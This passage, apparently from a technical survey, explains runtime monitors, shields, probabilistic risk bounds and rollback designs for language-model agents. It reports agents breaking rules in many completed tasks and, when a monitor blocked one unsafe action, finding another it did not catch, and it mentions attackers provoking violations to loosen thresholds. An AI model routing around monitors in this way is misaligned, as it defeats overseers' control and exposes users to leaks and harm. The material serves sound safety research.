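| | | files and documents, Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Most of the figures go up, partly because the software returns feedback on what was wrong and the model tries something else. AgentSpec's result in the shop shows that blocking can also keep the agent from completing tasks.

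The last row looks different if we count all completed tasks, including those where the agent broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 per cent of the file and document tasks without any checks and 18.6 per cent with Soteria, though without checks it broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed. Many of the rules in that test require good habits, such as reading a file back after writing it, and a user might gladly give up some of them to get more work done.

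Checks can also add time and cost. With the model Qwen3-32B, a customer service task took 480 seconds on average under Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds without it. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria raised the cost of an airline task from 32 to 80 cents, mainly because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. On the file tasks, which need only one plan, Soteria cut the cost from 97 to 43 cents.

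In another study of customer service agents, which Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe action, the agents found another that it didn't catch. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the verifier tax, and caution that the evidence for it comes from a single study.

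## Bounding the probability that a run goes wrong

A check on tool calls can't stop a harm it can't detect, such as a permitted email whose wording gives away a secret. For a rule against this kind of harm, the best available outcome guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability that a run breaks the rule. If the environment is small and fully known, a program can calculate that probability exactly.

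### Exact answers in a small world

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, did this for language models in three simple simulated tasks. Their environment model lists every state, every action and the probability of each outcome. Their tool then works out which states a particular language model can reach:

1. Describe the task and the current state in a prompt, and ask for the name of one action.
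2. Run the language model and extract the action from its reply. If the reply contains no valid action, use a default.
3. Look up which states can follow that action, and with what probability.
4. Repeat for each new state until no more appear.

The result is a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. The next state depends only on the current one. Storm, a program for checking probabilistic models, then calculates the probability that a run ever reaches a bad state. Write $x_s$ for that probability from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is itself bad and 0 if no bad state can follow. Otherwise

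$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, x_{s'},$$

the average over the states that can come next. There is one such equation per state, and together they have one solution.

In the Frozen Lake task, the agent crosses a 4-by-4 icy grid to reach a frisbee without falling through one of four holes. It moves in the direction it chose only a third of the time and otherwise slides sideways. The second task is to keep a taxi from running out of fuel, and the third is to trade shares without going bankrupt. The researchers compared five small language models with networks trained on each task by reinforcement learning:

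| Model | Falls in the water | Runs out of fuel | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 98% | 0% | no answer in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 100% | 15% |
| Gemma 3n | 96% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Trained network | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Mistral probably got its perfect score on the ice without ever reaching the frisbee. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions, which is exactly what an agent that always answers "up" would produce. Such an agent starts in the top row, can't go any higher, and slides left and right along the edge for ever, so it never falls in.

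The models are small and old, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The method's limits matter more. Each prompt contains only the current state, so the agent has no memory. If the prompt also contained the history, the tool would need a separate state for each history. A move on the ice can have three outcomes, so there could be up to $3^{20}$ (about 3.5 billion) histories after 20 moves, compared with 17 states without memory.

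Gross and colleagues also fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always got the same reply. The result is exact for those replies, but another seed could give a different policy with a different risk. Even the small chains can take a long time to build. With DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, building the chain for the 17 states of Frozen Lake took more than four hours.

### How small risks become a leak

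The same calculation works for the office assistant if we describe it with three states. It is *clean* if its memory contains nothing confidential, *holding* if its memory contains a secret, and *leaked* if the secret has gone outside. Suppose that at each step a clean assistant picks up a secret with probability 0.05, an assistant holding one leaks it with probability 0.02, and the assistant never returns to an earlier state.

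After one step, the assistant is clean with probability 0.95 and holding with probability 0.05. After two, it is clean with probability $0.95^2 = 0.9025$, and it has leaked with probability $0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001$. In general,

$$P(\text{leak within } n \text{ steps}) = 1 - \frac{0.05 \times 0.98^n - 0.02 \times 0.95^n}{0.03}.$$

| Steps | Clean | Holding | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 36.4% | 3.7% |
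| 20 | 35.8% | 51.5% | 12.6% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 47.9% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 21.1% | 78.3% |

About 44 per cent of 50-step runs end in a leak, although the risk at any single step is at most 2 per cent. The union bound is useless here because 50 steps at 2 per cent add up to 100 per cent. The chain gives a better answer because it accounts for how long the assistant is likely to hold a secret.

It also lets us compare remedies. Halving the chance of a leak from the holding state lowers the 50-step risk to 26 per cent, and halving the chance of picking up a secret lowers it to 31 per cent. Starting a new session with an empty memory every ten steps lowers it further, to 17 per cent, because the agent then has less time to leak a secret it has picked up.

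### Learning the chain from logs

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real agent, but *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from logs. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state, and the software counts how often one state follows another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 steps, and the stove was on one step later in 31 of those cases, which gives a probability of 16.85 per cent.

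A transition that never appears in the logs may still be possible, so the software adds one to the count of every transition except absurd ones, such as a crashed car reaching its destination.

During a run, a monitor looks up the probability that the agent, starting from its current state, will stay safe. If that probability is below a threshold, the monitor intervenes. For instance, if the probability is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, the monitor can stop the run, or it can add a warning to the agent's prompt with the rule, the current state and the risky transition.

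Given enough logged runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability, with confidence $1-\delta$. Wang and colleagues calculate that, for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 95 per cent confidence, the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The same guarantee is impractical for driving, because the car stays in the same state more than 99.9 per cent of the time and small errors in the rare transitions have large effects. A weaker guarantee, which covers only the one safety property and treats unseen transitions as impossible, needs between 185 and 1,016 runs.

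Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario, which is too few for the guarantee to apply to any of the monitors they tested. They acknowledge this, and say that their aim was to see whether the warnings are useful with little data. Even with enough runs, an error of 0.1 is large, because a calculated risk of 2 per cent could mean a true risk of 12 per cent.

The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything in the past that affects the future. If they don't, more logs won't help. The chain describes how the agent behaved in the logs, where it received no warnings, so it can't be used to predict what the agent will do after a warning.

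The driving tests used Apollo, a system with no language model. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios and raised no false alarms on safe runs. The earliest warning came 15.84 seconds before the violation, but three came less than a second before, and one of those only 0.01 seconds before, about a tenth of the time a single check takes. A threshold of 0.7 gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate was 100 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at 0.5.

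For the household tasks, the agent was based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warns below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halts below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halts below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halts below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halts below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent and kept 80.4 per cent of the original task completion. The strictest halting rule reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60 per cent, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten. These figures come from tests of whole runs, so their validity doesn't depend on whether the chain behind the monitor is correct. Dantas and colleagues include the 65 per cent figure in their review and conclude that the guarantees of runtime monitors cover only single steps or short horizons.

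### Does a chain without memory suit an agent with one?

Suppose an engineer records only whether the office assistant has leaked, which merges "clean" and "holding" into one state. In logs of ten-step runs, the average risk of a leak is about 0.38 per cent per step. A chain with that risk at every step predicts leaks in 17 per cent of 50-step runs. That is about right for five separate ten-step sessions, but the true figure for one 50-step session is 44 per cent. The prediction is too low because the assistant becomes more likely to hold a secret as the run goes on, and the merged state doesn't record whether it holds one.

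Dhodapkar and Pishori try to keep enough of the past in the state by recording the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five levels (safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated), and each level is one state in their chain.

In a single chain for all 40 tasks, an agent at the mild level had a 46.3 per cent chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5 per cent at the critical level. The mild level appeared riskier because the chain did not account for the type of task. Mild states were common in research and communication tasks, which always ended in a violation, while critical states occurred in tasks of every type. With a separate chain for each type, the risk rose with the level, as expected. In the communication tasks, the five-step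 risk was 85.1 per cent from the mild level and 96.9 per cent from the elevated level. In system administration and debugging, it was below 5 per cent from every level.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also tested the assumption that the next level depends only on the current one. Given only the current level, the model predicted the next level correctly 75.3 per cent of the time. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6 per cent, and adding a third raised it to 83.6 per cent. A statistical test also rejected the assumption. However, monitors with and without the previous level both caught 36 of the 38 violating runs in the test set and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe ones, so they kept the simpler model.

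The published counts suggest another explanation for the tie. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, whatever the agent did, would have caught 180 of the 186 violating runs (96.8 per cent) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe ones (11.7 per cent). The monitor caught 94.7 per cent and wrongly flagged 11.8 per cent. The type of task predicts violations so well in this data that the test can hardly show whether memory helps. The monitor may also perform worse on tasks of mixed risk than it did here. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6 per cent of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2 per cent of safe runs, but it didn't have the violation rates for each type of task.

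The chain also has no state for a finished task, so it calculates the five-step risk as if the agent will take five more steps. This overstates the danger for an agent that is about to finish.

An engineer could make the chain exact by using the whole transcript as the state, but then hardly any state would occur twice, leaving too little data to estimate the transition probabilities. Every learned chain for a language agent therefore leaves out part of the transcript. The most direct way to test the effect of this omission is to compare the chain's predictions with the share of new, full-length runs that go wrong.

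### Probabilities for separate layers

Bensalem and colleagues divide the safety of an agent into three layers and want a separate probability for each. A run is safe if all three layers work. The user layer checks a plan against the user's instructions, permissions and policies. The operational layer checks whether the agent may act under current conditions. The functional layer controls physical actions as they happen, for example by limiting the force of a robot's arm.

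In the paper's example, the layers have success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Their failure probabilities add up to 0.23, so by the union bound the run is safe with probability at least 0.77. The run can't be safer than its weakest layer, so this probability is at most 0.90. The exact value depends on how often the layers fail in the same runs.

To apply the chain rule, Bensalem and colleagues suppose that the user layer removes some plans that would have caused trouble later, which raises the other two figures to 0.94 and 0.96. The probability of a safe run is then

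$$0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 \approx 0.857 .$$

They also give a bound that uses the probability that each pair of layers fails together. With 0.02 for each pair, the bound is $0.77 + 0.06 = 0.83$. This is an upper bound, though they present it as a lower bound. Adding the three failure probabilities counts a run with two failures twice, and subtracting the pairs corrects this. But the subtraction also removes runs in which all three layers fail, so the formula can make the system look safer than it is. Their exact figure, which allows for triple failures, is 0.826. The chain-rule value of 0.857 is also supposed to be exact, yet it is higher than both, so the example's assumptions contradict each other.

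These probabilities are invented, and real ones would be harder to estimate. Steps within a run depend on each other, so the usual statistical formulas for independent samples don't apply. If the operator replaces the language model, someone has to estimate every probability again from new runs. An error of four percentage points in the second factor changes the final answer by more than three and a half percentage points.

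Bensalem and colleagues also claim that any adequate design needs at least three layers, because the information for different checks becomes available at different times. A system can compare a plan with the user's instructions before it observes anything. It can judge the surroundings only after observing them, and it can check physical motion only while the motion is happening. They argue that a two-layer design must therefore leave out a check, make one at the wrong time, or contain a third layer without showing it.

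The last possibility makes the claim hard to refute, because Bensalem and colleagues would count a single program that made all three checks as three layers with hidden boundaries. Their argument supports making three checks at three different times, but it does not support requiring three separate components. They reply that nobody can audit or measure the stages separately if the boundaries are hidden. That is a good reason to prefer visible boundaries, but it does not show that a system without them is unsafe.

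The argument also assumes that a run has one plan, one observation of the world and one period of action. The office assistant learns something new after every call and has no physical motion to control. One check at the interface is enough for a rule about recorded calls, such as "no outside email after reading a confidential file", however long the run is. Bensalem and colleagues concede that three checks in a row may be too slow for fast control.

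### Contracts that allow some failures

Bhardwaj's 2026 framework, Agent Behavioral Contracts, instead attaches a probability to the contract itself. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a contract as a set of preconditions, hard and soft invariants, governance policies and recovery mechanisms. The framework's measure of success is $(p, \delta, k)$-satisfaction, which Bensalem and colleagues summarise as the contract holding with probability at least $p$, at confidence $1-\delta$, over windows of $k$ steps.

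The length of the window matters when we turn this into a claim about a run. If a contract holds with probability 0.99 over any ten steps, a run of 100 steps divides into ten such windows, and by the union bound the probability that the run breaks the contract is at most 10 per cent.

The framework also has a Drift Bounds Theorem, which limits how far an agent's behaviour moves away from its contract. A simple model shows how recovery can produce such a limit. Suppose we measure the deviation as a number $D$, which grows by $\alpha$ at each step, while recovery removes a fraction $\gamma$ of it:

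$$D_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)D_t + \alpha .$$

The deviation then settles at $\alpha/\gamma$, however long the session lasts. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, this limit is 0.2. Without recovery, the deviation keeps growing. Such a limit is useful for faults that an agent can correct, such as an unsuitable tone, but of little use for leaks, because the agent cannot take back an email it has sent.

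In tests that Bensalem and colleagues cite, agents with contracts detected between 5.2 and 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) argues against one form of recovery, in which the system relaxes its own threshold after a violation, because an attacker could provoke violations on purpose to loosen the threshold. A person can usually review a wrongly blocked action and allow it, but harm from a wrongly permitted action may be permanent. The paper therefore recommends that recovery involve a person and never change the threshold automatically.

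### Counting failures in whole runs

Someone who tests whole runs doesn't need to know how the steps depend on each other, because each run counts as one trial that either fails or succeeds. If the true failure rate is $p$, then $n$ independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. At $p = 3/n$ this is about $e^{-3}$, or 5 per cent. So if $n$ runs produce no failures, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$.

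The limit is 1 per cent after 300 test runs without a failure, and about 2.1 per cent if two of the 300 fail. With a 1 per cent limit, a company that runs its assistant 10,000 times a month could still have 100 leaks a month. Lowering the limit to one leak a month would take 30,000 test runs without a failure.

The runs have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same task often aren't. METR tests AI agents on each task several times. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that all the repeats had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if they were independent. Suppose a tester gets 300 clean runs by repeating 30 tasks ten times each. If each task either always fails or never does, repeating a task adds no information, and the limit is about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

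The limit applies only to runs like those in the test. Suppose the assistant leaks in a fifth of the runs that involve a contract, and one test task in 100 involves one. The true failure rate is then 0.2 per cent, and the assistant has a 55 per cent chance of completing 300 test runs without a leak. If the legal department starts to use the assistant, and half of the department's tasks involve contracts, one in ten of its runs will leak.

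New tools can have the same effect. If the assistant gains access to a shared folder after the test, it can leak information in a way that wasn't possible during the test. Replacing the language model creates a new agent, so the count of clean runs starts again at zero. The count should also restart if developers fix a failure and repeat the same tests, because they have adapted the agent to those tests.

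Attackers are the worst case because they don't choose inputs at random. If one message in 10,000 makes the assistant leak, random testing will probably miss it. An attacker who finds that message can send it every time, which raises the failure rate for those runs to 100 per cent.

### Safe plans and unsafe runs

To save time, a tester might check an agent's plans instead of its runs. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested both plans and runs with simulated household robots. In the first experiment, language models wrote high-level plans, and software checked them against safety rules in temporal logic. In the second, the models also chose the detailed actions, and a more realistic simulator carried them out. The prompts in both experiments included the safety rules in formal notation.

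| Model | Safe plans | Safe runs | Runs both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.9% | 10.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.5% | 15.4% | 3.5% |

The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the two experiments used different simulators and tasks. Zhan and colleagues chose the second set of tasks for their physical hazards, such as liquids near electrical devices. But one cause of the gap would remain in a fairer comparison. The plan "turn on the oven, cook the food, turn off the oven" satisfies the rule that the oven must eventually be off, but it doesn't show whether the robot will put kitchen paper next to the hot oven. The robot's low-level controller also makes its own mistakes, and it has no safety checks while the robot moves.

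Zhan and colleagues ran each task five times and merged the runs into a tree, then checked that each rule held on every branch. This covers only the five recorded runs, not the others that could have happened. If a fifth of all runs are unsafe, five independent runs will all be safe about a third of the time, and the check will miss the problem.

### Do steps fail independently?

A tester who can't do thousands of long runs may want to measure the failure rate on short tasks and extrapolate. The simplest way is to assume a constant *hazard*, which is the risk of failure at a given moment for a run that hasn't failed yet.

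In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a constant hazard could explain METR's results. METR summarises each agent by its time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives about four minutes for GPT-4. With a constant hazard, an agent's time horizon is a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Forethought's edition of the essay gives a reason to expect this pattern. A long task consists of many steps, and each of them could end the attempt. Ord called the evidence only suggestive.

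Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to the data. The hazard in this distribution is constant if the parameter $k$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is lower. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ for AI agents were around 0.6, and significantly below 1 for every model. His estimate for people was 0.37.

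The choice of curve matters most for the very high success rates that safety requires. Here is what the two curves imply for an agent with a time horizon of one hour:

| Success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, $k = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts the 99 per cent horizon about 20 times higher. Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right, and that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

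Zhao raises a more basic objection. A curve of success against task length can't show how the hazard changes within a task, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant 10 per cent risk of failure at each step and the other half have 1 per cent. At the first step, the average risk is 5.5 per cent. After 20 steps, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, and the average risk among the remaining runs is about 2.2 per cent. The average falls even though the risk within each task stays constant. Zhao proves that curves like METR's are compatible with a hazard that rises within each task, however precisely we measure the curves.

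Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If two runs of a task usually succeed or fail together, much of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between tasks. Zhao describes a separate analysis of METR's data that uses repeated runs to correct for task difficulty. In that analysis, the hazard rises as a task goes on. This conclusion depends on the further assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the first steps of a short one.

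Zhao tested that assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models, using a task where software could check each step. Each model received the same problem at two lengths, one with twice as many steps. In every experiment, the models did worse on the first steps, which both versions shared, when the task was longer. Most of the effect on the first model, and about half on the second, seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt.

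These tasks are small and synthetic, and both they and METR's data measure wrong answers or unfinished work. Leaks may follow a different pattern. But an office assistant's prompt also grows as it works. If the longer prompt makes its steps less reliable too, an error rate measured in short tests will be too low for long runs, even when the steps are the same.

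## Blocking and correcting actions during a run

A monitor that can only block calls does little damage if the agent can safely stop at any point, but some tasks cause harm when they are left half done. Under ProbGuard's strictest halting rule, the household robot finished only about one task in ten, but an unfinished household task can usually be finished later.

### A transfer that stops halfway

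Suppose the office assistant has to move £500 from the company's reserve account to its payroll account. It has one tool for debiting accounts and another for crediting them, and the software checks each call. The debit passes because the reserve account holds enough money. The check then blocks the credit because the payroll account has reached its daily limit for automated deposits, so the £500 is now in neither account.

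The assistant could return the money to the reserve account, but that would also be a credit, and the reserve account doesn't accept automated deposits. If the assistant stops, the money stays missing. Each rule is reasonable and the check applied each one correctly, but allowing the debit was a mistake.

We can find out which calls to allow by working backwards from the states in which the assistant can safely stop. Call this set $D$. Here it contains the state before the debit and the state after the credit. Let $R_0 = D$, and repeatedly add every state from which some permitted call is certain to lead into the set, whatever the environment does:

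$$R_{k+1} = R_k \cup \{\, s \notin U : F(s,a) \subseteq R_k \text{ for some } a \in A(s) \,\}.$$

As before, $U$ is the set of unsafe states, $A(s)$ contains the calls that the ordinary rules permit, and $F(s,a)$ contains the states that can follow. $R$ is the set we have when there is nothing left to add. The software should allow a call only if every state that can follow is in $R$. By the invariant rule, the run then never leaves $R$, so the assistant always has a safe way to finish, undo or stop. If the assistant doesn't use it, the software can.

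| After the debit | Way out | Should the software allow the debit? |
|---|---|---|
| The credit is certain to succeed | finish | yes |
| The credit may fail, but returning the money always works | undo | yes |
| Both may fail, but the money waits in a holding account that staff check | stop | yes |
| Both may fail, and there is no holding account | none | no |

This requirement is stricter than the invariant rule. If missing money doesn't count as unsafe, an assistant that waits forever after the debit satisfies the invariant rule but fails this requirement, because it has no way out of that state.

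Unclear results make the calculation harder. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message from a web service doesn't prove that the service did nothing. If the credit times out and the assistant returns the money, both accounts may end up with £500. The environment model therefore needs a state for "credit unknown", and that state belongs in $R$ only if the assistant can reliably find out whether the credit went through. A unique reference number helps if the bank stores it with the payment, but the assistant's own log can't replace the bank's record.

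### Undoing steps and holding them back

In a pattern called a saga, database engineers split a long transaction into small ones and give each a compensating operation that undoes its effects. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) discusses using sagas for language agents. One existing framework, SagaLLM, relies on a language model to find the inputs for the compensating calls, so the model can get the undo wrong. *POLAR* (2026) adds that people can audit such a rollback only after it has run. But the requirement above calls for a way out that is known before the first step.

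*CoAgent* (2026) requires each tool's developer to write the undo in advance. Each tool has one part that saves what the undo will need, one that does the work, and one that reverses it. For a command that deletes a database, the first part saves a copy. External emails and completed payments can't be reversed, so the software delays those calls until every agent with priority has committed its work.

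A system can also hold back outgoing effects until the end of a run. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that makes reversible changes in a separate copy, keeps outgoing messages in an outbox, and checks the whole sequence before it releases anything. For the customer feedback summary, this check would cover the customer records and the mailing list before the email was sent. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also discards unsent effects if a task fails, and compensates for those already sent where it can. Holding effects back doesn't work if the agent needs a reply to its email before it can continue.

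Few agent systems offer any of this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### A backup controller

A moving car can't simply do nothing, so control engineers have long designed systems that replace an unsafe action with a safe one. In the Simplex design, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) summarises, a complex, unverified controller normally runs the system. A monitor tracks the system's state and switches control to a simple, verifiable backup when the system comes close to danger. The backup doesn't have to do the same job as the main controller, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes, so a car's backup might only brake.

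The monitor has to predict which states the backup will succeed from. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the guarantee holds for any backup if these predictions are accurate, but a weak backup has to take over more often. In the earlier car example, if the brakes slow the car by 4 m/s² instead of 5, the gap it needs to carry on at 20 m/s rises from 60 metres to 70.

The car also keeps moving while the backup takes over, so a half-second switch adds 10 metres to the distance it needs. *Physical AI* (2026) lists enough lead time and rules for handing control back among the conditions for safe switching.

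The backup must also take the system somewhere it can stay. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires the vehicle to reach a set of minimal-risk states in finite time without breaking a safety rule on the way, and to be able to remain there. A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway hasn't reached such a state. The minimal-risk states play the same role as $D$ in the transfer example.

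### The smallest correction

Switching between two controllers can make a system jerk back and forth near the edge of the safe region. An *action filter* avoids this by choosing the safe action closest to the proposed one. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe filters that use a function $h$ of the state, which is zero or more in the safe set. With $u_p$ for the proposed action, the filter solves

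$$\min_u \|u - u_p\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(f(x,u)) \ge \beta(h(x)),$$

where $\beta$ limits how fast the safety margin may shrink in one step.

For the braking car, let $h = d - v^2/10$, the gap minus the stopping distance. Suppose the gap is 50 metres, the speed is 20 m/s, and the controller keeps proposing to hold the speed constant. The margin $h$ is then 10 metres. The backup design brakes fully. A filter that only requires $h \ge 0$ one second later brakes at 2.3 m/s², but this uses up the whole margin, so the car has to brake fully from then on. If the filter must preserve at least half the margin each second, it brakes harder at first and more evenly:

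| Design | Braking in first second | Braking in next second |
|---|---|---|
| Backup controller | 5.0 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| Filter that keeps $h \ge 0$ | 2.3 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| Filter that keeps half the margin | 3.6 m/s² | 4.1 m/s² |

The guarantee covers runs of any length if the model of the motion is right and every safe state has an available action that satisfies the condition. As with barrier certificates, the hard part is finding a suitable function. According to Wang and colleagues, a calculation on a grid can approximate the largest possible safe set, but only for systems with few variables.

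There is no standard measure of distance between tool calls, so "the closest safe call" has no obvious meaning for a language agent. Removing one recipient from an email is a tiny edit, but it may defeat the purpose of the message.

### A shield computed in advance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a *shield* from a safety rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the run as a game in which the agent plays against the environment and loses if the rule is violated. One way to compute the shield is to start with all the states that don't yet violate the rule, then repeatedly remove any state from which the environment can force the run out of the set whatever the agent does, until no more states can be removed. During the run, the shield permits only actions that keep the game in the remaining states.

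In the transfer example, suppose money may be missing for at most two steps. If the credit and the return can both fail, no action is guaranteed to restore the money once it has been missing for two steps, so the computation removes that state. It then removes the state with money missing for one step, and the shield therefore blocks the debit.

A shield works with any agent. It can give the agent a list of safe actions before the agent chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Its model of the environment can be coarse but must include everything the real environment might do.

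Some shields also keep required goals achievable but don't force the agent to pursue them. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) state this limit for their shield in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*.

### MENTOR

Language agents often get stuck when software blocks a call without suggesting another. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to book a flight while DynaGuard, a language model, judged each call. DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it misread a rule about asking the user for confirmation. The agent kept trying the same three calls until it reached its limit.

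MENTOR, published in October 2026, is a shield that also gives advice. A language model first translates a company's written procedures into temporal logic and constraints on call arguments. Software then builds a game between the agent and its environment and marks which calls in each state are unsafe and which make progress. MENTOR keeps a list of open duties, such as a trip the agent still has to book, and normally prevents the agent from finishing while any remain.

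In one example, a user asks for a business-class flight from Toronto to Chicago. The company requires a distance check before any booking, and permits business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. If the agent tries to book first, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the distance check. If the agent then tries to book business class without an urgent reason, MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy. This second suggestion is the closest thing here to an action filter, since it changes only one argument of the call.

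Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on eight domains from three benchmarks. They ran each task five times and counted it only if all five runs succeeded. Four of the domains come from MANTRA:

| MANTRA domain | GPT-5.4 mini, without → with | Claude Haiku 4.5, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% → 77% | 64% → 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% → 63% | 58% → 72% |
| Retail | 21% → 40% | 23% → 26% |
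| Airline | 34% → 61% | 55% → 64% |

The standard errors are between 5 and 8 percentage points, so the smallest gains may be chance.

The gains were larger on AgentOrca's two domains. With Qwen3, a small open-weight model, the score rose from 37 to 80 per cent for the bank and from 23 to 92 per cent for healthcare. The larger Qwen3.6 started higher, and its score rose from 82 to 90 per cent for the bank and from 87 to 92 per cent for healthcare.

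The last two domains, patient intake and customer service, come from SOP-Bench. Anand and colleagues left them out of their main results because the benchmark's scoring doesn't check the arguments of calls. In patient intake, 68 per cent of unshielded Qwen3's supposedly successful runs included a registration that contradicted the agent's own lookups. With MENTOR's advice, no successful run had this problem.

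Weak models sometimes don't follow advice, so MENTOR can also change the probabilities of their next tokens. It rules out tokens that lead only to unsafe calls and favours those that make progress. This raised Llama 3.1's scores on MANTRA from roughly 5–20 per cent to 30–60 per cent, but on AgentOrca, advice alone worked better for every model.

The game calculation's guarantee covers the formal rules and the events as MENTOR records them. Nobody has proved that the formal rules match the written procedures, and a language model still has to turn the user's request and some tool results into formal facts. In the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, replacing GPT-4.1 with the small model Gemma 4 for this job cut the share of tasks that one agent completed successfully in all three runs from 79 to 7 per cent.

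Completion isn't guaranteed either. On MANTRA, MENTOR stops refusing to let the agent finish after 25 calls, even if duties remain open.

### Guardrails that learn from outcomes

Pandya, Bland and colleagues presented *From Refusal to Recovery* at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The paper describes guardrails that learn when to intervene and what to do instead. The team trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, as a guardrail by reinforcement learning in simulators. Their method estimates how close a run will come to failure if the guardrail does its best from that point on, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over the run.

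Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance from failure in state $s$, with a negative value once the run has failed. For a car this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge; for a shopping agent it is the budget minus the cost of the cart. After action $a$ leads to state $s'$, training adjusts the guardrail's estimate $Q$ towards

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Big\}.$$

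Here $z$ and $z'$ are the text histories before and after the action, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that helps the training converge. If the car is 10 metres from an obstacle after the action, but every way forward passes within 2 metres, the estimate should approach 2. A negative estimate means that the action makes failure unavoidable, so the guardrail replaces that action with the one that has the highest estimate.

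In the driving tests, a car had to cross a field of obstacles. The following table shows how the guardrails did when they chose every action:

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of training, with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Pandya and colleagues', with text only | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on single actions judged by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained | 39.5% | 59.4% |
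| GPT-4o, untrained | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The untrained models are old by now, so the comparison shows little about current ones.

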